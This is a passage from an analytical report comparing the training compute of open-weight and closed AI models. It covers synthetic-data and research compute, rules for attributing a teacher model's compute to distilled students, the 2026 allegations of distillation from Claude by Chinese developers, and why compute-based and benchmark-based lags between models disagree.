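No published estimate confirms or refutes that prediction, but OpenAI had enough chips. A run of GPT-4.5's size needs about 124,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. That was about a third of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and 7% a year later.

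In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". He didn't expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027. If the hardware-based guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos 5 is right, Anthropic reached that size sooner, but neither the guess nor the forecast has been confirmed.

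### Synthetic data from a developer's own models

A model that writes training data performs a forward pass for each token. Writing D_s tokens with a generator that has N_g active parameters therefore takes 2N_gD_s FLOP. Relative to the 6ND needed to pre-train the new model, the cost is:

(1/3) × (N_g / N) × (D_s / D)

If the generator is as large as the new model and writes all of its training data, generation adds a third to the compute.

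The Institute of Foundation Models produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for K2-Horizon. It trained the largest model, which has 23.6 billion active parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens of real and synthetic text, so pre-training took 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cost of the synthetic text depends mainly on the size of the generator:

| Active parameters of the generator | FLOP for 10 trillion tokens | Relative to the largest model's pre-training |
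|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.0 × 10²² | 3% |
| 23.6 billion, like the largest K2-Horizon model | 4.7 × 10²³ | 22% |
| 104 billion, like Kimi K3 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 97% |

These are minimum figures. A generator that rewrites an existing document also has to read it, which takes about as many FLOP as writing a text of the same length. Developers also discard some of the output, and Vattikonda and colleagues include discarded attempts when they count the compute used to produce training examples. If a developer keeps a fraction p of the output, each kept token takes 2N_g / p FLOP. Rewriting documents and keeping half of the results would raise the 22% to almost 90%.

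However, one set of synthetic data can serve many models. Four of the smaller K2-Horizon models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. One of them, a dense model with 32 billion parameters, took 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as the largest model. Pre-training all six models took about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so generating the synthetic data with a model that has 23.6 billion active parameters would add only 6% to the total. Any rule for dividing that added compute among the models is somewhat arbitrary, and a developer can reuse the data years later for a model not yet planned.

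When a rival's stronger model generates the data, generating it takes the same amount of compute, but anyone estimating the total must also decide whether to count the compute used to train that model.

### Research compute

Before a final run that takes months of chip time, a developer trains many smaller models to compare architectures, data mixtures and training settings. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said on a podcast that before a large run "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Developers also train full-sized models they never release.

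In post-training, research is hard to separate from the final run. The Allen Institute for AI spent about nine days post-training its Olmo 3 model. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute ran each stage several times with different settings because theory offers little guidance on which settings suit a given model. Testing intermediate versions also took a significant share of the compute, since reasoning models write long answers.

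Denain and Wu estimate what share of developers' R&D compute spending goes to final training runs, including post-training. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), two Chinese developers that publish most of their models, had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
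| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted each model's training compute from FLOP into dollars, using assumed prices and utilization rates. Halving the assumed utilization would double the cost of the final runs and therefore their share. MiniMax's share also depends on Hailuo 02, a video model that accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training costs and could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes video research.

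A developer that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can see which ideas worked. MiniMax's higher share fits that theory, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Experiments leave chips idle when they fail or depend on other experiments that haven't finished, while engineers work hard to keep chips busy during a final run. If final runs achieve twice the utilization of other R&D work, the 9.6% of spending that OpenAI put into them would correspond to about 18% of its R&D FLOP. More than four-fifths of OpenAI's R&D compute would still be missing from the usual figures.

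### Gaps between companies

Unlike the usual training-compute figures, company spending on R&D compute includes research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. According to their filings, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $142 million in the first nine months of the year and $183 million in the first six, respectively. At the same pace over the full year, MiniMax would have spent about $190 million and Z.ai about $370 million, which would make Anthropic's spending about 22 times MiniMax's and 11 times Z.ai's.

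These ratios are rough. Epoch AI's two figures for Z.ai together imply that the company spent only about $33 million in the second half of 2024. Its spending was rising fast, so its full-year total for 2025 could be well above $370 million, which would make the gap smaller. The figure also excludes hardware that Z.ai owns. For MiniMax, Epoch AI's two analyses give almost the same amount for nine months and for twelve, and using twelve months raises the ratio to 29. A dollar may also buy different amounts of compute in the United States and China.

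Epoch AI's AI Chip Users data, published in September 2026, measures capacity directly. It gives these estimates for the end of 2025, in chips equivalent to an Nvidia H100:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
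| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis because it comes from disclosed power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts that capacity into a compute estimate by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia sold that year, since OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gets a similar total by dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 by a plausible price per chip-hour.

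The other estimates are weaker. One source for Anthropic's capacity is an internal memo from OpenAI, a competitor. For DeepMind and Meta's lab, Epoch AI has to guess how their parent companies divide chips among AI models, cloud customers, and uses such as ranking posts and advertisements.

All five estimates include the chips that serve customers, so they don't measure research compute alone. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving in 2025. If OpenAI had around 800,000 H100-equivalents on average that year, the half used for R&D would have performed about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 30% utilization. GPT-5's estimated training compute is less than 2% of that.

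There are no comparable figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, but individual data centers give some idea of the hardware available in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI based this on satellite images of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the likely mix of Huawei's Ascend chips. The site had about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 41,000 in May 2026. Another building should bring it to 104,000 around the end of 2026.

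According to Epoch AI, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. That implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, compared with an estimated 700,000 for Amazon's site in New Carlisle. Using all of Colossus 2 for 90 days at 40% utilization would yield about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, so a single site could support a larger training run than the New Carlisle figure suggests.

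On the same assumptions, Horinger could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is 26 times what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro and more than six times the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. So China has at least one site that could in theory train an open-weight model with far more compute than any released so far. But Ascend chips may not reach 40% utilization in a large run, and Huawei may divide the chips among many customers, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the site any one open-weight developer can use.

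### How the omissions change the gap

Leaving out post-training can distort the gap in either direction. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 includes reinforcement learning, while the V4-Pro figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP covers only pre-training. The 52-fold gap between them is therefore somewhat too large. If post-training added 10% to V4-Pro's FLOP, the gap would be 47-fold. When both figures cover only pre-training, the gap is more likely to be too small, because closed developers seem to have invested more in post-training. If reinforcement learning is 30% of a closed model's total and 5% of an open-weight model's, a 13-fold gap in pre-training is an 18-fold gap in total training compute. Pre-training figures fairly likely understate the gap for models from 2025, but this is less likely for K3 and other recent open-weight models with heavy reinforcement learning.

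We don't know whether counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would widen or narrow the gap. Closed developers don't disclose how much of this data they generate or which models they use. If both sides generate data in proportion to their training compute, the ratio stays the same. If only the open-weight developer generates data, using a model about the size of its new one, the published gap might be 20% too large. Using a much larger generator or discarding a lot of the text could double the open-weight model's compute and halve the gap, but that would be unusual.

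Including research compute would not change the ratio between developers if they all spent the same share of their R&D compute on final runs. OpenAI seems to spend a smaller share than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Its R&D compute spending was 35 times MiniMax's, but its spending on final runs was only 15 times as high. For Z.ai, the ratios are 23 and 18. Comparing only final runs therefore understated the gap in resources by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. The evidence for this is moderate for MiniMax and weak for Z.ai, whose share is within the margin of error of OpenAI's.

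The understatement is probably worse for comparisons that use GPT-5, because OpenAI's R&D compute budget nearly doubled in the same year that its flagship model's training compute fell.

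## How should a teacher's compute be attributed to a distilled student?

For most comparisons, the best count for a distilled model is its own training compute plus the compute the teacher used to generate the training data, with the teacher's training run listed separately. Adding the teacher's full training run to the total would double the figure for one well-documented student of DeepSeek-R1. It would also eliminate any gap between a closed model and an open-weight model that learned from it, because the student's total would always be larger than the teacher's. Distillation probably lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, but only because someone has already trained the teacher.

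### What counts as distillation

Distillation originally meant training a student on a teacher's output probabilities, as in a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. If a training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra," ordinary training pushes the student to predict only "Canberra" after "is". A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 2%, and distillation pushes the student toward all of these probabilities, so each token carries more information. The teacher has to process every token the student trains on. The developer also needs the full list of probabilities, which usually means having the teacher's weights.

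Most people now use "distillation" for a simpler practice, in which the teacher writes text and the student trains on it like any other text. This requires only the teacher's answers, so it also works with closed models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" would be a better name for the practice. The datasets have grown from about 10 million tokens in Stanford Alpaca (2023) to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 (2025), according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*.

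DeepSeek used the probability method to merge its own specialist models into V4. The final model attempts a task, and a specialist then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the attempt. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the quantity that training reduces as:

L = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialist i)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The weight wᵢ sets how much specialist i counts. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists. It compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens because an estimate that took less compute often made training unstable. If one specialist of the same size processes each attempt, the method takes 10N FLOP per token for a model with N active parameters, the same as reinforcement learning with one reference model.

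V4 has no outside teacher, and its specialists presumably all started from its own pre-trained base. The estimate should therefore count the shared pre-training once and include each specialist's extra training in V4's post-training compute. Adding ten specialists' full training compute to V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would give over 10²⁶ FLOP, even though DeepSeek pre-trained the base only once.

### Five rules and a worked example

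Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, express the cost of distillation as a sum of three terms. With the usual approximation of 2N FLOP for a forward pass, it is:

C ≈ 6N_S·D_S + a·2N_T·D_S + b·6N_T·D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number the teacher was trained on. The values a and b, each between 0 and 1, are the fractions of the compute for running and training the teacher, respectively, to include. Setting both to 0 counts only the student's training compute. Setting a to 1 adds the compute used to run the teacher, and setting b to 1 adds the teacher's whole training run. A value of b between 0 and 1 attributes a share of that run to the student. A fifth rule, which the formula doesn't cover, counts the compute the student would have needed without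 a teacher.

DeepSeek published enough about R1's students to try all five. It fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the same 804,745 examples. These average 5,355 tokens each and total 4.3 billion. The largest Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train on 18 trillion tokens. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating the examples took at least 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on them took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per pass, and DeepSeek made two or three passes. Epoch AI estimates R1's own training compute, including its base model, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

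| Rule | Added to the base model's 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | Fine-tuning: 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Student and generation | Fine-tuning, plus at least 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Whole teacher | The above, plus 4 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Shared teacher | The above, but with a sixth of the teacher: 6.7 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| No teacher | Depends on the test | Over 3.5 × 10²⁴, perhaps 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

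One option is to count only the student's own training, in which fine-tuning adds less than 0.1% to the base model's compute. This figure is the easiest to check and accurately describes what the student's developer had to do. But it makes the student look remarkably efficient, because so little training produced a strong reasoning model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls the omission of the teacher a "distillation loophole" and finds it in recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It proposes counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system. As worded, that would include a developer's own teacher but not a rival's.

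**Student and generation.** The 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for writing the examples is a minimum because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning question and kept only correct ones. Creating the data took 5,000 chip-hours, which is at most 3.6 × 10²² FLOP at the chips' full 8-bit speed, or 1% of the base model's compute. Any figure in this range leaves the total almost unchanged. DeepSeek also used the same examples to train R1 itself, so generating them for the six students took no extra compute.

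**Counting the whole teacher** doubles the student's figure. Adding up the totals for all six students would then count R1's training run six times. It is also unclear how many earlier models to include. About 6% of the tokens are general examples, some of them from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data, and V3 had learned some of its reasoning from the R1 series. V3's pre-training text also accidentally included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. If one of those models was GPT-4, tracing every ancestor would add another 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

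A deeper problem with attributing a teacher's compute to its student is that the compute may not reflect how much the student learned. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss, so two teachers with the same loss teach equally well even if one took far more compute to train. If something similar holds for benchmark scores, a student could learn about as much from Kimi K2.5 as from Grok 4, which has nearly the same ECI. The whole-teacher rule would add 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the student's total for Kimi K2.5 and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4.

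Dividing R1's compute equally among its six students adds 19% to the count for Qwen2.5-32B. But R1 also answers users' questions, and other developers can train on its outputs, so its compute could instead be divided by share of tokens generated. If R1 had generated a trillion tokens in total, the 4.3 billion in this dataset would account for 0.4% of its compute, or 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Nobody knows the real total for a model that anyone can download, and because that total keeps growing, the compute attributed to the student would shrink every year after its release.

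Sharing works better for resource use that a developer can observe. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measures the energy used to generate a dataset and divides it by the energy saved each time a student trains on it instead of on ordinary data. By this calculation, it takes about 6 to 23 students to recover the energy used to generate synthetic text, with more needed when the students are smaller. The calculation excludes the energy used to train the teacher.

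**No teacher.** DeepSeek ran an experiment that comes close to testing this rule. It trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps:

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
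| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Each step used 512 attempts. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, the run took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, five to seven times as much as generating the examples and fine-tuning on them. The resulting model still did worse than the distilled student on every test. Without a teacher, the student would therefore have needed more compute than this to do as well, but the experiment doesn't show how much more, or whether reinforcement learning on this base model could ever have matched fine-tuning on R1's examples.

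The alternative is to estimate how much more pre-training would have produced the same scores. Epoch AI's Anson Ho finds that distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 models saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude on MATH. A threefold saving would put the compute needed without a teacher at about 10²⁵ FLOP, and a hundredfold saving would put it at 3.5 × 10²⁶. Like imputed compute, this figure measures test performance, expressed in FLOP.

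The choice of rule depends on the purpose. An estimate of what it takes to build such a model today should count the compute used to train the student and generate the teacher's outputs, because the teacher already exists. If the owner of the best teacher withheld it, the no-teacher figure would be more relevant. The whole-teacher rule measures how much compute the world used before this student could exist.

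### How much compute does distillation save?

Busbridge and colleagues ran the most careful experiments, training small models from scratch on teachers' output probabilities. Their students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training when the teacher's compute was not counted and the student's own training compute was modest. With enough compute, ordinary training always caught up, though this took more compute for larger students.

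Busbridge and colleagues found that distilling a single student always gave a worse result than training that student directly when the compute budget also had to cover the teacher's training. They note that the opposite result would be strange. Distillation can still be worthwhile for a developer that makes several students or also sells access to the teacher.

Beyond a certain point, a student can learn less from a stronger teacher because it can no longer imitate the teacher's probabilities well. This is called the capacity gap, and it depends on how well each model can learn as well as on their difference in size.

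Busbridge and colleagues also calculated how a developer should divide its compute if it has to train a teacher first. For a student with more than about 10 billion parameters and a total budget above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer should split compute roughly equally among training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. Counting only the student's training would then leave out about two-thirds of the compute. However, none of the experiments can have used more than about 4 × 10²² FLOP, so this result extrapolates at least 250-fold. The experiments also measured loss on English web text, which is little evidence of how students learn to reason from a teacher's written solutions.

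R1's students provide evidence about reasoning:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

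The smallest student keeps 86% of its teacher's score on MATH-500 but only 36% on AIME, a harder test. The MATH-500 result alone would suggest that distillation had compressed R1's ability into a model with one twenty-fifth of the active parameters. A larger student doesn't guarantee a better result. DeepSeek also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data. Its base model took nearly twice as much compute to train as Qwen2.5-32B, but the distilled Llama scored slightly lower than the distilled Qwen on AIME (70.0%) and slightly higher on GPQA Diamond (65.2%).

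These results can't isolate the effect of the teacher, because the students also learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering. The experiment with reinforcement learning alone is a better control. It brought Qwen2.5-32B to 47.0% on AIME without a teacher, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. Much of the apparent compute saving over models like GPT-4o therefore comes from long reasoning, which a developer can also teach without distillation.

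Ho describes the R1 students as learning from output probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes fine-tuning them on written examples. This difference makes the result more relevant to open-weight developers, because it shows how much a student can gain even if its developer can't see the teacher's probabilities.

Olmo 3 is a broader test of how much compute distillation saves. Ho credits it with outperforming the best open models of its size, but *Olmo 3* claims only that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model comes close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. It used about a sixth as many training tokens as Qwen and, because the two models are the same size, about a sixth of the pre-training compute. Distillation saved at most the difference.

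OpenAI's "mini" models suggest a similar saving. Judging by their speed, Ho thinks they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. People comparing answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall, where a small model has less room to store facts.

The two V4 models show a similar contrast. V4-Flash used about a quarter of V4-Pro's pre-training compute, and DeepSeek gave both the same kind of post-training. DeepSeek reports that, at their highest reasoning settings, Flash scored 91.6% and Pro 93.5% on LiveCodeBench, but Flash scored 34.1% and Pro 57.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions. DeepSeek's description doesn't establish that Flash learned from Pro, so these results are evidence more about what fits into a smaller model than about distillation.

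These results fit Ho's guess that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap but probably doesn't close it. The evidence is thin, though, and mixes savings in tokens, parameters and compute. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Distillation can save far more when the student needs only a narrow set of skills.

### The allegations of 2026

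On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude's outputs to improve their own models, in violation of its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges and attributes them to the three companies with "high confidence". The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of the compute involved. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggested that an exchange might average 10,000 tokens, and Ho uses that figure. The last column below assumes a teacher with 400 billion active parameters, Epoch AI's guess for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

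| Developer | Exchanges (at least) | Tokens | Compute to process them (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 2.7 × 10²² |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ |

Even MiniMax's total is only about 2% of a 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run, so counting the compute used to generate the data would barely change the gap. But the amount of data isn't trivial. MiniMax's 130 billion tokens would be 30 times the dataset that DeepSeek used for R1's students, and Lambert thinks a set of roughly that size could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. DeepSeek's 1.5 billion tokens would be about a third of the R1 students' dataset.

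Token counts also leave out some of what a teacher can provide. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so Claude acted as the reward model in reinforcement learning. A grade takes few tokens but can influence thousands of tokens of the student's own attempts. Anthropic also says that developers can use a model to create tasks for reinforcement learning. In both cases the student learns from its own attempts, so any accounting rule based on the amount of copied text measures the teacher's contribution poorly.

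Anthropic argues that the apparently rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it doesn't estimate how much weaker their models would otherwise have been. It also has a stake in the answer, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the accusation for Fortune as part of a long debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

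In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, and China rejected the accusation, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence that Kimi K3 was distilled, and that some emphasized its technical innovations. On September 8, US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation. Two days later, Anthropic published a second report, which also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and others of mishandling their users' data, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that these disclosures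 don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless. Its spokesperson, quoted by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, said that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and that the US applies a double standard. This defends distillation in general but doesn't settle what any one company did. DeepSeek's own account, in *DeepSeek-R1*, concerns an earlier model and a different teacher. The company acknowledges that V3's pre-training text contained OpenAI answers but says it didn't add them intentionally.

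Lambert accepts that distillation helps Chinese developers, particularly on benchmarks, but argues that it explains only part of their progress. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he calls it "not a panacea" and predicts that restricting it would not decide the balance between open and closed models. One of his reasons is that a model built to work in many environments typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and its developer has to build the infrastructure and pay for the compute.

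Developers can also use open-weight models as teachers. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, expects more of them to do so, since these models are easier to modify and now strong enough to remove much of the need for Claude or GPT. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes frontier models' outputs as a good way to start a model reasoning, but not the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to frontier models would be a temporary setback, mostly for smaller independent companies.

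Lambert's case is more convincing than the claim that distillation explains most of the progress. Moonshot's alleged 34 billion tokens are equal to only 0.2% of the 15 trillion on which it continued pre-training Kimi K2 to make K2.5. High-quality examples can have a disproportionately large effect, as they did on R1's students, so distillation could still have had a large effect on particular skills. Public evidence isn't enough to measure this effect. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different models overuse. Ho says such comparisons could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but he is unsure how much weight they deserve.

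### Closed models have teachers too

Closed developers also distill their own larger models. Anthropic says that frontier developers do this "routinely" to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. A rule that adds teachers to open-weight models alone therefore biases the compute gap. Suppose a closed developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, doesn't release it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that took 10²⁶. An open-weight developer then trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, partly on the smaller closed model's outputs. The gap depends on whose teachers the analyst counts:

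| Teachers counted | Closed model (FLOP) | Open-weight model (FLOP) | Compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| The open-weight model's only | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 |
| The closed model's only | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 40 |
| Each model's direct teacher | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 |
| All ancestors of both | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.98 |

The whole-teacher rule isn't useful even when applied to both models. If the analyst traces every ancestor, the open-weight student's total includes all the compute that went into its closed teacher, so the closed-to-open ratio is always below 1. The gap would vanish after a single fine-tuning run on the closed model's outputs, however little the student learned.

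Open-weight models can also have larger, unreleased teachers. Meta used Llama 4 Behemoth to teach the open-weight Maverick through codistillation, in which a small model learns from a much larger one while both are training. Maverick took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Adding Behemoth's estimated 5.2 × 10²⁵ would make Maverick the largest open-weight model by training compute, ahead of Llama 3.1-405B. The ratio between Grok 4's compute and that of the largest open-weight model would then fall from 13 to 9, even though Meta had not released a larger model.

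The compute used to run the teacher also matters more for Maverick than for R1's students, because Maverick learned from Behemoth during pre-training. Behemoth has 17 times as many active parameters as Maverick, so running it separately on all of Maverick's training tokens would take 5.6 times Maverick's own compute and raise Maverick's total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Codistillation avoids much of this extra compute by reusing calculations from Behemoth's own training.

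Closed and open-weight developers also train on text from each other's models, as do developers in different countries. Thinking Machines, an American company, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If K2.5 had learned from Claude, a full count of Inkling's training compute would include Claude's, even if Thinking Machines had never used Claude.

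Counting each model's own training compute plus the compute used to run its teachers avoids most of these problems, if the analyst does so for both open-weight and closed models. This is difficult in practice because closed developers rarely say which models taught their products or how much text those models produced, though Anthropic has ruled out a larger teacher for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An analyst who adds teacher compute wherever the information is available will mostly add it to open-weight models, which makes the compute gap look smaller than it is.

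## Why do compute-based and score-based lags disagree?

When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, the model was 37 months behind the closed frontier in training compute. On the ECI it was only about eight and a half months behind, because GPT-5 had reached the same level in August 2025. Both lags can be right, because methods improve for everyone and a given score takes less compute each year. With a tenfold compute gap, shared progress alone would leave open-weight models about ten months behind in scores, which is close to their lag on private benchmarks. But shared progress can't explain the lags of three or four months that people quote most often. Either open-weight developers get more out of their compute than closed ones, or something is wrong with the scores or the compute figures.

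### How far behind the scores are

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on the ECI since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average for the year so far at four months. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the ECI each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, even if the closed model is probably better. Requiring the open-weight model to have a higher ECI instead would raise the average lag to six months.

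Lags on cybersecurity tests are somewhat longer. Epoch AI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits, into an index called the Cyber ECI. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM 5.3, the top open-weight model on that index, six to seven months behind closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cyber tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for GLM 5.2 and V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

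Raschka uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined score designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached its score to when its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by December 3 it was 93 days.

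| Tests | Date | Score-based lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI | May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Nine public benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 8–10 months |
| AISI cyber tests | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber ECI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 | 93 days |

The lags for public and private benchmarks are measured differently, as the time between a closed model first crossing a fixed score, such as 40%, and an open-weight model crossing it. This tends to give longer lags than Raschka's method. For example, when Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, it passed the 150.0 that GPT-5 had scored more than eight months earlier. But closed models had passed K2.6's own score by November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so the lag at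 that level was about five months. The difference is larger for Llama 3.1-405B, the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4's ECI. It came out 16 months after GPT-4, but only 71 days after a closed model first reached Llama's own score on the Progress Index.

A short lag in months can also hide a large difference in scores. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, 14 points above Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro's lag is short because a closed model reached its score only recently, but the top closed score then rose quickly.

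### How large an efficiency advantage the lags imply

From the definition of effective compute, it follows that for any pair of models:

compute gap = effective gap × efficiency advantage

The effective gap is the closed model's effective compute divided by the open-weight model's. The efficiency advantage is the open-weight model's algorithmic efficiency divided by the closed model's. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of G each year, a score-based lag of t months corresponds to an effective gap of G^(t/12).

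Suppose closed developers' training compute grows fivefold a year and their efficiency triples, so their effective compute grows by a factor of G = 15 a year. A four-month lag is then a gap in effective compute of 15^(4/12), or about 2.5 times. If the gap in training compute is tenfold, open-weight models must be about four times as efficient as closed ones (10 / 2.5).

The result changes a lot with the assumptions. The table gives the efficiency advantage that a four-month lag implies for different compute gaps:

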